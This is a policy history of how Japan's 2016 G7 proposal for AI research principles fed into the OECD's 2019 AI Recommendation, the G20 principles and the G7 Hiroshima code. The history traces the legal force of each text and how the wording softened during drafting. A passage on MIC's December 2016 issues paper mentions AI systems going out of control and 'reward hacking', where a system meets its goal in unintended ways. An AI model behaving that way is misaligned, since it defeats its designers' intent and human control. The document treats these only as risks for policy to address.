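# How Japanese proposals at the G7 led to international AI principles and a code for AI developers

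## Which bodies and texts are involved, and what force do they have?

In April 2016, Japan proposed eight principles for artificial intelligence (AI) research and development to its partners in the G7, seven large industrial democracies, at a meeting in Takamatsu. Three years later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted what it describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Within weeks the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD text. In 2023 Japan chaired the G7 again, and G7 leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Since 2025 companies have been able to publish reports through the OECD on how they apply the code.

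None of these texts is a law, and nobody can take a government or a company to court just for ignoring one. They differ in who agreed to them and in whether anybody checks that they are followed, mostly because of how the three bodies work.

### How the three bodies produce a text

The G7 holds a yearly summit, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) lists as bringing together the leaders of France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada and the European Union. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. The seven countries take turns holding the G7 presidency for one year, and the country that holds it sets the agenda and hosts the leaders' summit and separate meetings of ministers. Japan held the presidency in 2016 and again in 2023.

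G7 leaders often delegate work to ministers. At Taormina in May 2017, they called on their industry and information technology ministers to develop part of an action plan, and the ministers responded with a declaration from Turin that September. In Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders directed ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. This began the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on generative and other advanced AI.

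A G7 text needs the consent of every member, so a paper that the host distributes is not a G7 text until the members agree to it. In 2016, the eight principles appeared on a single sheet, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, labelled "distributed material". The ministers agreed to a different document, a joint declaration of 34 paragraphs. There they promised to follow up "at the Presidency's discretion" at future meetings, which left the next chair free to drop any subject. CAIDP records that the Hiroshima work has so far continued under this arrangement, through the presidencies of Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026.

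The OECD is a much more formal organisation than the G7. Twenty governments signed its founding treaty in December 1960, and it now has 38 member countries and more than 3,500 staff at its Paris headquarters. All the G7 countries belong to it, but China, Russia and India do not. National officials and outside specialists prepare texts in more than 300 committees and working groups. The Council, which has a representative from each member country and the European Union, adopts them.

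Article 6 of the OECD's treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), gives each member one vote and requires all members to agree on a recommendation, unless they unanimously choose another rule for a special case. A member can therefore block a draft. It can also abstain, in which case the recommendation passes and applies to the other members. The Digital Policy Committee, which then had a slightly different name, approved the AI draft in March 2019, and the Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Countries outside the OECD may also sign up, and any government that has formally done so, member or not, is called an "adherent". The Japan Times (2019) reported that June that 36 members and six other countries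 backed the text.

Like the G7, the G20 has a rotating chair and no staff of its own, but its membership is far more varied. In 2019 it consisted of the European Union and nineteen countries: the G7 members plus Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. Eight of the nineteen were outside the OECD. The G20 also works by consensus, which is harder to reach among such varied members.

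When G20 ministers met at Tsukuba in June 2019, with Japan in the chair, the form of their texts depended on whether they had consensus. The ministers adopted a joint statement, and MIC's newsletter, *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy*, reported the first G20 agreement on AI principles. On trade, where many ministers voiced serious concerns about current tensions, the chairs also issued a separate Chairs' Statement. Ibaraki Prefecture's record book, *G20 茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合* (2020), reproduces this statement, which the chairs describe as their own "assessment of the broadly shared views" of the ministers. Such a summary commits only the chairs. The AI principles had a higher status, but the ministers still worded their support carefully. In the annex on AI, the G20 (2019) "supports" the OECD's principles for people and organisations that work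 with AI, but only "takes note of" the OECD's recommendations to governments. In diplomatic usage, taking note of something does not imply agreement with it.

### What a government promises when it signs up

Every text in this history is soft law, meaning agreed rules or principles that are not legally binding and carry no legal penalty. Japan wanted this from the outset. The Japanese minister at Takamatsu, Sanae Takaichi, proposed guidelines as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework", according to slides for MIC by Tsuchiya (2018).

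An OECD Recommendation is one of the stronger forms of soft law. According to the OECD's page on its legal instruments, Decisions bind all members except those that abstained, while Recommendations are not legally binding. A Recommendation is "a political commitment", and adherents are expected to "do their best to implement" it. Under the AI Recommendation, governments should promote five general principles and follow five recommendations in their own policy, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change. The wording gives them a good deal of discretion, since it mostly uses "should" and repeatedly adds "as appropriate".

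An adherent that does nothing to implement the OECD text faces little consequence beyond some embarrassment. The Council has instructed the Digital Policy Committee to report on how adherents implement the text, which it first did in 2024, and such reports let governments compare themselves with their peers. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), which concerns a different field of OECD standards, describes OECD instruments as "void of sanctions" and backed only by peer pressure. That assessment includes the OECD's binding Decisions. A state that defies a Decision breaks a legal obligation, but the OECD cannot punish it.

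A treaty, by contrast, binds governments under international law once they have signed it, ratified it under their own constitutions and deposited a formal document to prove it. Leaving also takes a formal step. Under the OECD's founding convention, for example, a member must give twelve months' notice. The AI Recommendation needed no ratification, which made it quicker to adopt and revise than a treaty needing dozens of ratifications would have been. The Council adopted it twelve months after the committee decided, in May 2018, to set up an expert group. It then revised the text in November 2023 and again in May 2024, partly to take account of generative AI.

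Voluntary principles can be agreed quickly, but CAIDP told the G7 in June 2025 that they leave the law too unclear to protect people's rights. It asked the leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law and to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. The two positions are compatible if governments later write the voluntary principles into statutes, since the principles would then have served as a quick first draft of the law, but CAIDP's objection holds if governments never do so.

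A G7 or G20 statement has weaker institutional support than a Recommendation. Governments outside the group have no formal way to adhere, and no standing committee has to report on what members did. Such a statement remains relevant mainly because leaders mention it again. In Osaka, three weeks after the Tsukuba meeting, the G20's leaders declared that they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles" (declaration reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2019). They reaffirmed the principles in South Africa in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025).

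The Hiroshima code of October 2023 is more unusual because governments wrote it for other organisations, mostly companies, to follow. Its 11 actions are voluntary. The G7 has no staff to check on anyone, so it turned to the OECD. Italy's G7 presidency explains in *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) that it asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code. The result was the voluntary questionnaire in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which opened on 7 February 2025. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a streamlined version with smaller companies in mind.

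### An earlier case: the 1980 privacy guidelines

Soft law from the OECD should be taken seriously because it can end up in statutes. The standard example is the OECD's main guidelines on privacy, a Recommendation that dates from 1980. Japanese officials evidently had this in mind when they drafted the 2016 handout, which says the new discussions should start by "referring OECD guidelines governing privacy, security, and so on", though it does not name a particular text.

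The OECD first turned its attention to cross-border data flows in 1969. A seminar followed in 1974 and a large symposium in 1977, after which an expert group under Michael Kirby of Australia drafted the privacy guidelines. The Council adopted them on 23 September 1980, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980). They contain eight basic principles, the same number as the Takamatsu handout, though this may be a coincidence. One is that an organisation should collect personal data only within limits and by lawful means. Another is that it should state its purpose by the time it collects the data. A third gives individuals the right to see data about themselves and have errors corrected.

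Legislators widely adopted these ideas. JIPDEC (2021), a Japanese body that works on data protection, reported that the eight principles had entered data protection laws around the world and the privacy framework of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies. Project DISCO's *OECD Endorses Governing Principles on Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, and adds that trade agreements refer to the guidelines. When the OECD surveyed its adherents for a 2021 report, every government that replied had privacy legislation and an authority to enforce it.

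That last finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only the governments that replied, four decades after adoption. A country can also have a privacy law for reasons unrelated to the OECD. Sweden passed one in 1973, before the OECD adopted its guidelines. The OECD also reports that governments repeatedly refer to the guidelines as the bedrock of their national frameworks. This is better evidence, though the OECD is again reporting on its own success.

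The precedent also may not carry over fully to AI. The current privacy guidelines tell member countries to "adopt laws protecting privacy", set up enforcement authorities and provide for sanctions. Several of the principles are already worded much like law. For example, the right to see one's own file within a reasonable time could go into a statute almost unchanged. The AI Recommendation does not ask for an AI law. It says governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate" their regulatory frameworks, with the stated purpose of encouraging innovation and competition for trustworthy AI, and a government could do this fully without ever passing a statute on AI safety.

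### The chain of texts, and two questions about it

The table lists the main steps. The dates for the Hiroshima summit and code come from CAIDP's timeline. The Turin entry refers to an annex on AI that the G7 ministers attached to their declaration (G7, 2017).

| Date | Who acted, and where | Text | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 April 2016 | G7 ministers, Takamatsu | Joint declaration; Japan separately hands out its eight draft principles | Political statement; the handout is a national proposal |
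| 26 September 2017 | G7 ministers, Turin | Annex on "human centric AI" | Political statement |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD Council | OECD AI Principles | Recommendation: a political commitment by adherents |
| 8–9 June 2019 | G20 ministers, Tsukuba | G20 AI Principles, which leaders welcome at Osaka on 29 June | Non-binding |
| May 2023 | G7 leaders, Hiroshima | Mandate for the Hiroshima AI Process | Political instruction to ministers |
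| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders | Hiroshima code, with 11 actions | Voluntary, for organisations that develop advanced AI |
| 7 February 2025 | OECD | Reporting framework for the code | Voluntary |
| 28 May 2026 | OECD, Paris | Version 2.0 of the framework | Voluntary |

The sequence of events does not by itself show that each step led to the next. *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024) roughly suggests that it did, in a slide that puts the 2016 proposal at the start of a timeline running to the OECD and G20 principles. Yoichi Iida, a senior MIC official, was unusually well placed to know, because at the time he chaired both the OECD's digital committee and the G7 working group on the Hiroshima process. But he was also a Japanese official presenting Japan's achievements. The OECD's own account begins with a forum on AI that it held in 2016 and a conference in 2017, and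 the background note to its Recommendation does not mention Takamatsu.

Some of the links are documented. At Turin, the G7 ministers wrote that they were "building on the debate initiated by" the Takamatsu meeting. The G20 principles repeat OECD text and credit the OECD for it. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the code "builds on the OECD AI Principles". The link from Turin to the OECD's 2019 text is much less certain, because in 2017 the ministers only looked forward to more dialogue "supported by the OECD". Japan did have channels through which it could have pressed its ideas. MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting* notes that an OECD director, Andrew Wyckoff, attended the Takamatsu meeting as an observer. Japan also chaired the G7 in 2016 and 2023, the G20 in 2019 and the OECD's ministerial meeting in 2024. A chair can put a subject on the agenda,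 but only a comparison of the drafts can show whether Japan also supplied the wording.

The other question is whether the later texts kept the safety content, meaning the parts about preventing harm and keeping people in charge of the systems they build. Controllability, the ability of people to direct, correct or stop an AI system, is the most useful principle to trace. It was one of Japan's eight principles in 2016, but the OECD's 2019 principles had no heading of that name. An explicit provision came only in May 2024, eight years after the Takamatsu meeting, when the OECD Council added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

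## What did Japan propose in 2016 and 2017, and what did the G7 accept?

Japan's eight principles came from MIC, whose field includes communications, and its officials thought about AI mainly as something that people would connect to networks. In February 2015 the ministry set up a study group on the society that increasingly intelligent information and communications technology (ICT) might bring about. A second panel studied "AI networking", the ministry's term for connecting AI systems to the internet and to each other. In slides on this panel's work, MIC divided the process into four stages. In the first, each AI system works separately, perhaps over the internet, to support people. In the second, AI systems form networks and coordinate automatically in each sector of society. In the third, these networks extend people's abilities, and in the fourth, people and AI networks coexist.

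The panel called the society it hoped for the "Wisdom Network Society". Much of that idea is too vague to test, but its focus on networks had practical consequences. A narrow AI system can affect far more people when it is connected to other systems, so MIC wanted its guidelines to cover any AI that could connect to a network. Networked services also cross borders, which *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018) gives as a reason for international discussions.

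The plan also had more immediate reasons. Earlier in April 2016, The Japan Times connected it to AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which had recently beaten a grandmaster for the first time. The newspaper also mentioned concern that AI could eventually threaten people, and a government estimate that AI would bring Japan around ¥121 trillion by 2045. An estimate for almost thirty years ahead can only be rough, but it suggests that the government wanted AI to succeed commercially at least as much as it feared it. The newspaper also expected Japan to ask for fair competition among AI companies at the same meeting. The ministry's advisers later made the economic case more directly in the preface to the Conference toward AI Network Society's *国際的な議論のためのＡＩ開発ガイドライン案* (2017), the draft guidelines that grew out of the Takamatsu proposal. They wrote that a country with an ageing population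 and few births could use AI to solve its own problems, and could help other countries by sharing what it learned about developing AI with care.

The second panel came up with the idea of going to the G7. Its interim report recommended international principles for AI research and development, modelled on the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security. MIC then took the recommendation to Takamatsu, according to an issues paper its officials wrote in December 2016, *「ＡＩ開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けた国際的議論の用に供する素案の作成に関する論点整理*.

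### The eight principles in the handout

The handout concerned what MIC called "AI to be networked". It asked for the following:

1. **Transparency:** ensuring that people can explain and verify how the AI network system behaves.
2. **User assistance:** giving consideration so that the system can assist users and offer them suitable choices.
3. **Controllability:** ensuring that humans can control the system.
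4. **Security:** ensuring that the system is robust and dependable.
5. **Safety:** giving consideration so that the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
6. **Privacy:** giving consideration so that the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
7. **Ethics:** respecting human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development.
8. **Accountability:** researchers and developers being accountable to users and other people concerned.

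Developers would have to "ensure" transparency, controllability and security, but only to "give consideration" to safety and privacy, a difference that later mattered. The principles may be stricter about control than about danger to life because a developer can build a means of control into a system and test it, whereas the harm a system does also depends on who uses it and for what. The handout was a starting point for discussion, as its title indicated, and has no explanation of the principles, no test for whether a developer has met them, and nothing about who would check.

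### What the ministers agreed at Takamatsu

The G7's ICT ministers had not met for 21 years, so AI was one of many subjects on the agenda. The most concrete goal they adopted was to bring 1.5 billion more people online by 2020. The Japan Times reported that Takaichi told reporters after the first day that she had introduced the eight principles and that her colleagues had generally supported her call for further discussion.

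Later Japanese accounts went further. In its final report of 2016, which MIC's December paper reproduces in part, the panel on AI networking wrote that the other countries had approved the proposal for international discussions. According to the July 2017 preface to the draft guidelines, the G7 had agreed to continue discussions towards such guidelines, with the help of the OECD and other international organisations. In March 2018, Tsuchiya wrote that the participating countries "agreed to her proposal". Intellectual Property Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018) reports a more cautious account by a speaker named Tominaga, who told an international meeting only that Japan had "suggested" that the G7 take the lead.

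These accounts are compatible if Takaichi proposed holding a discussion, as Tsuchiya describes it. The texts that the ministers adopted do not show that the G7 accepted the eight principles, although "agreed to her proposal" could easily be read that way.

The G7 ministers adopted a charter, a joint declaration and an annex to the declaration. AI appears in paragraph 27 of the declaration, under the heading of fostering innovation. There the ministers reaffirmed their commitment to encouraging research on "emerging technologies", listing the internet of things, big data, 5G, AI and robotics. They planned to make sure that their policies took account of the "broader societal and economic implications" of these technologies while staying neutral between them. The paragraph does not mention Japan's handout and contains no principles for developers or anything else specific to AI.

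The annex comes closer to what Japan wanted. It lists projects on which particular G7 members would welcome partners. In one entry, "Japan, Germany and Italy welcome collaboration" on studying ICT services that use networked AI, autonomous systems and robotics. The three countries would discuss and share information on "possible principles in development of networked AI" and on its social and economic effects. The idea of AI principles appears nowhere else in the three documents, and the word "possible" leaves open whether there would be any.

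The annex was essentially a list of national projects, and most entries name a single country. No entry names more than three members, and Japan's AI item names three, so the absence of the others does not show that they opposed it. Italy and Germany were useful partners because Italy was about to take over the G7 presidency and Germany the G20 presidency. It is unclear whether they joined for that reason. The German delegate, Machnig, told reporters that his government and Italy's wanted to carry the initiatives from Takamatsu into both groups, but he was speaking about digital policy in general.

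The closing press conference is the best record of the other governments' interest in AI. In her opening statement, reproduced in MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), Takaichi mentioned predictions by others that AI would some day match human intelligence, and said she believed it would bring revolutionary change to society and the economy. She wanted the G7 to work with the OECD and other organisations to assess AI's effects and "develop AI development principles". Seven heads of delegation then gave their impressions of the meeting. They talked about internet access, free flows of data, privacy and the internet of things, but none mentioned AI.

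A reporter from the Kyodo news agency then asked the British minister, Edward Vaizey, about the eight principles. Vaizey praised the Japanese government's "very sensible approach in raising the issue of AI" and said that the meeting had helped to move the subject up his own government's agenda. Britain, he said, would like to work with Japan "in refining these principles". This is the strongest endorsement on record from another government at Takamatsu, although Britain had not put its name to the AI entry in the annex. But Vaizey was giving a courteous answer at a press conference chaired by his host, and he treated the principles as a draft by offering to help refine them.

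Japan therefore left Takamatsu with permission to continue. Three governments said in writing that they would share information on possible principles, a fourth offered help, and nobody is recorded as objecting. Japan also planned a seminar to keep the work going until Italy's presidency, and Takaichi promised to report concrete achievements at the next meeting.

### How the draft changed in Tokyo

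MIC needed a fuller text to have something to report, so it set up a new advisory body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, which first met on 31 October 2016. At the second meeting, on 15 December, MIC officials presented their issues paper. They framed nearly everything in it as a question to the members, so the paper is a record of what MIC was prepared to consider, not a finished draft.

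The officials already had the OECD in mind as the publisher. Throughout the paper they noted where each part would go in an OECD guideline. The principles for developers would form the annex to a Council recommendation, and the advice to governments would go in the recommendation itself. They also compared the layouts of the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy, security and cryptography, and suggested copying the security and cryptography guidelines, which explain each principle right after stating it.

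The paper went much further than the handout on controllability. Officials suggested that if an AI system was likely to go out of control, or if the likelihood was uncertain, its developer should first test it in a closed space, such as a laboratory, with no connection to outside networks, before anyone used it in society. Developers should also make sure that people, or other trustworthy AI, could supervise the system and stop, disconnect or repair it. The officials asked whether there should be technical standards for emergency stops, and how to supervise an AI that improved itself or developed other AI.

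Some of this came from research on AI safety. The paper cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence and work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. It also cites a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues for the problem of "reward hacking", in which an AI system formally achieves its goal in a way its designers did not intend. The ministry discussed the possibility of losing control of AI unusually directly for a communications ministry in 2016.

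Members of the conference added practical points. Kurihara proposed testing systems in a restricted environment, which he called an "AI ranch". Itakura pointed out that an emergency stop could itself cause an accident, so developers would need a procedure for handing control back to people. Hori wanted developers to take every available step to keep systems from becoming uncontrollable, and thought society might need AI systems to control other AI systems. This is sensible if there are too many networked systems for people to watch, but it leaves open who controls the supervising system.

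The officials also looked for ways to make developers follow the principles without a law. Governments could attach conditions to the AI they bought and the research they funded. They could also use the market, through voluntary certification. A developer would submit information about a system, and an independent body would certify that the system met the principles. If the certified system later injured a third party, the law might treat its user as free of fault. Customers would then have a reason to prefer certified AI, which would give developers a reason to seek certification. The scheme has a gap, since a victim who cannot claim against the user must claim against somebody else. The officials recognised that markets would not protect everything, and suggested that governments consider specific rules where human rights were at stake.

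They thought it was too early to consider legal regulation. They wrote that AI was in its infancy and that governments should share information and monitor developments, at least until harm became much more likely.

The conference completed its draft guidelines on 28 July 2017. According to MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017), they contained nine principles. Under the new one, collaboration, developers should consider whether AI systems can connect and work with each other. This fits the original idea of networked AI but has little to do with preventing harm.

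The conference put collaboration first in the final draft of the principles. According to the December paper, the officials had also considered starting with transparency and controllability, which would have opened the list with the problems most particular to AI. However, people who quote a list usually quote only its first few items, and the officials worried that these examples would lean too heavily towards risk. With collaboration at the top, anyone who cited the first two or three principles would also mention a benefit.

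Five "basic philosophies" guided the whole text. Tsuchiya gives them in English:

- Achieve a human-centred society.
- Share the guidelines internationally as non-binding soft law, along with examples of good practice.
- Keep a balance between the benefits and risks of AI networks.
- Stay neutral between technologies and avoid placing an excessive burden on developers.
- Review the guidelines constantly and revise them flexibly.

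The second and fourth of these limit what the principles can require, and the principles reflect those limits. The table compares the handout and the December paper with the July draft, as the Conference toward AI Network Society explained it in its official overview, *報告書2017* (2017).

| Principle | Handout, April 2016 | Ideas in the issues paper, December 2016 | Draft guidelines, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
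| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | For high-stakes systems, ensure that people can verify inputs, outputs and communications; for the system's judgements, try to do so within reason | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain judgements, within reason |
| Controllability | Ensure control by humans | Test risky systems in a closed space; ensure that people or trusted AI can supervise, stop, disconnect or repair them | Pay attention to controllability; try to check it in advance; attend to supervision by people or trusted AI as far as reasonably possible |
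| Safety | Give consideration to danger to life and body | Build in safety measures at the design stage | Give consideration to harm to life, body and property; try to take measures as far as the technology allows |
| Accountability | Be accountable to users and others | Explain the system to users and consult others; give guidance on developers' responsibility | Make efforts to be accountable |

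Between April 2016 and July 2017, the main verb became weaker in four of the original eight principles, the ones that had required the most of developers. For transparency, controllability and security, "ensure" became "pay attention to". Under the accountability principle, developers now had only to "make efforts" to fulfil their accountability. The other four principles, three of which were already mild, kept roughly the same verbs.

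The phrase "by humans" also disappeared from the principle on controllability. The explanation beneath it still mentions human supervision, but allows supervision by trusted AI instead.

Not all the changes went in this direction. The safety principle now covered property as well as life and body. Under the ethics principle, developers should try to prevent unfair discrimination that results from biased training data, and should bear international human rights and humanitarian law in mind. The draft also defined its terms and explained each principle, which made it far more useful than a single sheet to developers who wanted to follow it. But almost every explanation included a qualification, usually that a step was only desirable, or only necessary where the technology allowed, and developers who did not want to follow the draft could cite these qualifications.

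The plans for putting the principles into effect became weaker as well. In the July overview, the conference expected governments to encourage dialogue, support communities of AI developers and promote research, but it did not list the procurement conditions or certification scheme from December. It left for later study how to divide responsibility after an accident and how to protect users, for example through insurance. It also listed technology for monitoring, stopping and disconnecting other AI systems as a subject for future research.

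### What developers objected to

The public had two opportunities to comment on the guidelines. The first consultation, on the issues paper, closed on 31 January 2017, according to MIC's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017). The second was on the draft of the full report. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *報告書２０１７（案）* (2017) includes a section on the direction the guidelines should take in light of the first consultation. The conference's replies to the main comments from both rounds are attached to the final report.

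Before the first consultation closed, Maruyama, a member of the conference's subcommittee on the principles, made the clearest objection on behalf of developers. He warned that a high bar for transparency could hold back the development of AI. Even the makers of deep learning systems often cannot explain how the systems reach their results, so he proposed asking for "reasonable transparency" instead of complete transparency. Kuze, another member, doubted that anyone could guarantee either transparency or control, though he thought developers had to do something. Jitsuzumi wanted restrained guidelines because, he argued, nobody could foresee how AI would develop, and later generations should decide the details.

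Maruyama largely got his way. In December the officials had accepted a limit of reasonableness for an AI system's judgements, but they still wanted developers of high-stakes systems to ensure that people could verify the inputs and outputs. By July the limit applied to inputs and outputs too. The conference also added a note that it did not expect developers to disclose their algorithms, source code or training data. The note would have reassured companies worried about trade secrets. It was also consistent with the Takamatsu declaration, in which the ministers had opposed general rules requiring companies to give access to the source code of mass-market software as a condition of selling it.

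His argument is hard to dismiss for explanations. If nobody knows how to explain a deep learning system's judgements, requiring an explanation amounts to banning such systems, at least for the purposes the requirement covers. The argument is much weaker for inputs and outputs, which a developer can record even if nobody understands what happens in between. Takahashi, another member, had made nearly the same point when he listed logs of a system's actions and communications among the things any type of AI could be expected to provide. The July draft relaxed both the requirement for explanations and the one for inputs and outputs.

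From the start, the guidelines also made a concession to researchers. They would not apply to work in closed spaces, such as laboratories and well-secured test environments, but only once a developer connected a system to an outside network. MIC's officials cited academic freedom and the lower chance that a risk would spread. In December they had wanted to add that developers should use the time in the laboratory to prepare to comply.

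The second consultation probably mattered less than the first for the question of regulation. An earlier version of the conference's draft guidelines, attached to the draft report, already states that it would not be appropriate for international guidelines to aim at introducing regulation. The final preface keeps this statement and mostly adjusts the wording around it. It describes AI as still "in the course of development" rather than "developing rapidly", and the purpose now includes both increasing the benefits of AI and limiting its risks. In December the officials had called regulation premature. The later position is a little firmer because it rules out regulation as an aim of the guidelines.

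Preferred Networks, a Japanese deep learning company, raised a more basic objection in May 2018, after the text was already finished. Its *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), sent to a different government panel, on principles for a "human-centred AI society", criticised MIC's definition of AI software. MIC had defined it as software that can change its own outputs or programs during use, for example by learning from data. By that definition, the company wrote, AI includes the ordinary software that turns typed Japanese syllables into characters, because it reorders its suggestions according to the user's earlier choices. Online shops and social networks that adapt to each user would count as well. The company argued that if the government meant information systems in general, it should write principles for those and drop the word AI.

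Preferred Networks distinguished this broad sense of AI from human-like general AI, which nobody yet knew how to build, and from systems based on statistical machine learning. The risks and benefits differ between them, and the company feared that rules based on one kind would cause confusion when applied to another. Such rules might needlessly prevent benefits or fail to cover the real risks.

This is a fair criticism of the July draft, which applied to every developer of any AI that could connect to a network. MIC chose this broad scope because a modest system may become dangerous in combination with others. But principles that apply equally to a typing aid and a self-driving car cannot be very strict, because a strict duty would be absurd for the typing aid. The company did not mention this problem, which the officials had partly avoided in December by reserving some duties for systems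 that could endanger life or that people used for important decisions about individuals. The broad definition and the objections about burden therefore both pushed towards milder wording.

It is less certain which changes developers caused. The July text meets Maruyama's concern quite closely, and its promise to avoid an excessive burden is plainly meant for people like him. Yet the ministry had wanted a non-binding text since Takamatsu, and it was writing for an international audience that preferred one. At a symposium the conference held in March 2017, participants from Japan, the United States and Europe also favoured a non-regulatory approach. A text meant for adoption by consensus at the OECD would probably have become softer eventually, even without complaints from Japanese industry.

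### What the G7 accepted at Turin

When the G7's ministers met in Turin in September 2017, Japan had a complete draft to show them, but many more initiatives on AI were under way by then. The conference's overview from July lists those its members had been following. The White House had started a series of workshops on AI in May 2016, and Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded the Partnership on AI that September. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had published a discussion document on ethical design in December. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had produced the Asilomar principles. Most of this work began after the Takamatsu meeting, which supports Japan's claim to have been early, but it also means that governments looking for ideas for AI principles after 2016 had several sources.

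At Turin, all the members adopted a separate annex on "human centric AI". This was real progress for Japan after half a sentence in 2016 and an entry with three countries' names on it. The ministers traced the debate back to Takamatsu and named MIC's guidelines, but as an example of the "national and international events" that had helped people exchange views, not as a text that governments could adopt.

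The ministers recognised a need for "further information sharing and discussion", but they did not adopt any of the nine principles, even in a weaker form, or ask developers to do anything. They also acknowledged that it was important to research the economic, ethical, cultural and legal issues thoroughly, explore approaches to policy with companies and other groups, and understand how workers would acquire the skills they needed.

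One passage overlaps with Japan's list. The ministers noted that discussions were under way about nine subjects: economic growth, job creation, productivity, innovation, accountability, transparency, privacy, cybersecurity and safety. The last five correspond to five of Japan's original eight principles. Controllability, on which MIC's officials had done some of their most original work, is missing. However, a list in a ministerial annex is weak evidence of what governments thought, and the ministers introduced this one with "inter alia", so they did not mean it to be complete.

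The most successful term from Japan's proposals was "human-centric". Since 2016, MIC's panels had used the idea of a human-centred society to mean that people should be in charge of AI networks and make active use of them. In Turin the ministers used the term more loosely, to mean developing AI in harmony with their laws, policies and values. Their main declaration, which Tsuchiya quotes, included a shared vision of human-centric AI that "drives innovation and growth in the digital economy". Every government could agree to that, including those that had shown little interest in Japan's principles the year before.

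The OECD-supported dialogue that the ministers had looked forward to came a month later, when MIC and the OECD held a conference on AI in Paris.

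## How did the OECD write its 2019 principles, and how much came from Japan?

More than 40 people spoke at the conference that MIC and the OECD held in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017, according to CSISAC (2017), the council that represents civil society groups at the OECD. *AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies*, the OECD's summary of the conference, reports that the speakers broadly agreed that AI's rapid development called for national and international policy frameworks. The OECD's staff already had a rough plan for working out what those frameworks should contain.

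OECD staff had announced their plan eleven months before the Paris conference, on 17 November 2016, at a half-day forum on AI for the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy. Anne Carblanc, who headed the division that served the committee, closed the forum with a timetable, according to the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017). The OECD would do analytical work in 2017 and invite outside groups to a discussion that September. If members agreed, it could then consider developing guidance or a draft Council Recommendation during 2018. The discussion became the Paris conference and took place a month late, but the staff otherwise kept to this order.

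### From the expert group to the Council

According to the OECD's background note to the Recommendation, the committee formally agreed in May 2018 to set up an expert group on principles that would build trust in AI and encourage people to adopt it. The committee planned to draft a Recommendation in 2019. The experts would propose what the principles should cover, and the governments on the committee would write the text. The outcome was still uncertain on 10 October, after the group's first meeting. In *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation to members of parliament that day, Perset and Nishigata (2018) put a question mark after "OECD Council Recommendation on AI".

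The group had 55 members, according to the OECD's list of participants. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the parent committee, led it. Thirty-one members, including Min, sat in delegations from 23 countries. South Korea and the United States had three each and Japan had two, Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo and Susumu Hirano of Chuo University. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part although they were not OECD members, but nobody came from China. The European Commission sent two officials. Business had four seats, trade unions two, civil society two and the technical community one. The other 13 members were invited experts, including Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind.

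The group met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2019 and in Dubai in February. It had two subgroups. One, with moderators from Mexico and Slovenia, worked on a definition of AI. The other, with moderators from the United States and France, divided the life of an AI system into stages, from design to operation.

After the Dubai meeting, the committee drafted a Recommendation from the experts' final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the result at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The Council adopted it on 22 May. The six non-members that signed up with the 36 members were Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

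A country that wanted particular wording in the text could therefore seek it mainly in two ways, through its experts until February and through its delegates on the committee in the following weeks. The first route is better documented. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two people in the group, says the OECD "reviewed" the experts' proposals and then developed them into the principles.

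### What the Council adopted

The first part of the OECD's Recommendation contains five principles. Most of the duties in them fall on "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including organisations that only deploy or operate one.

1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being:** people and organisations should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as extending human abilities, reducing inequality and protecting nature.
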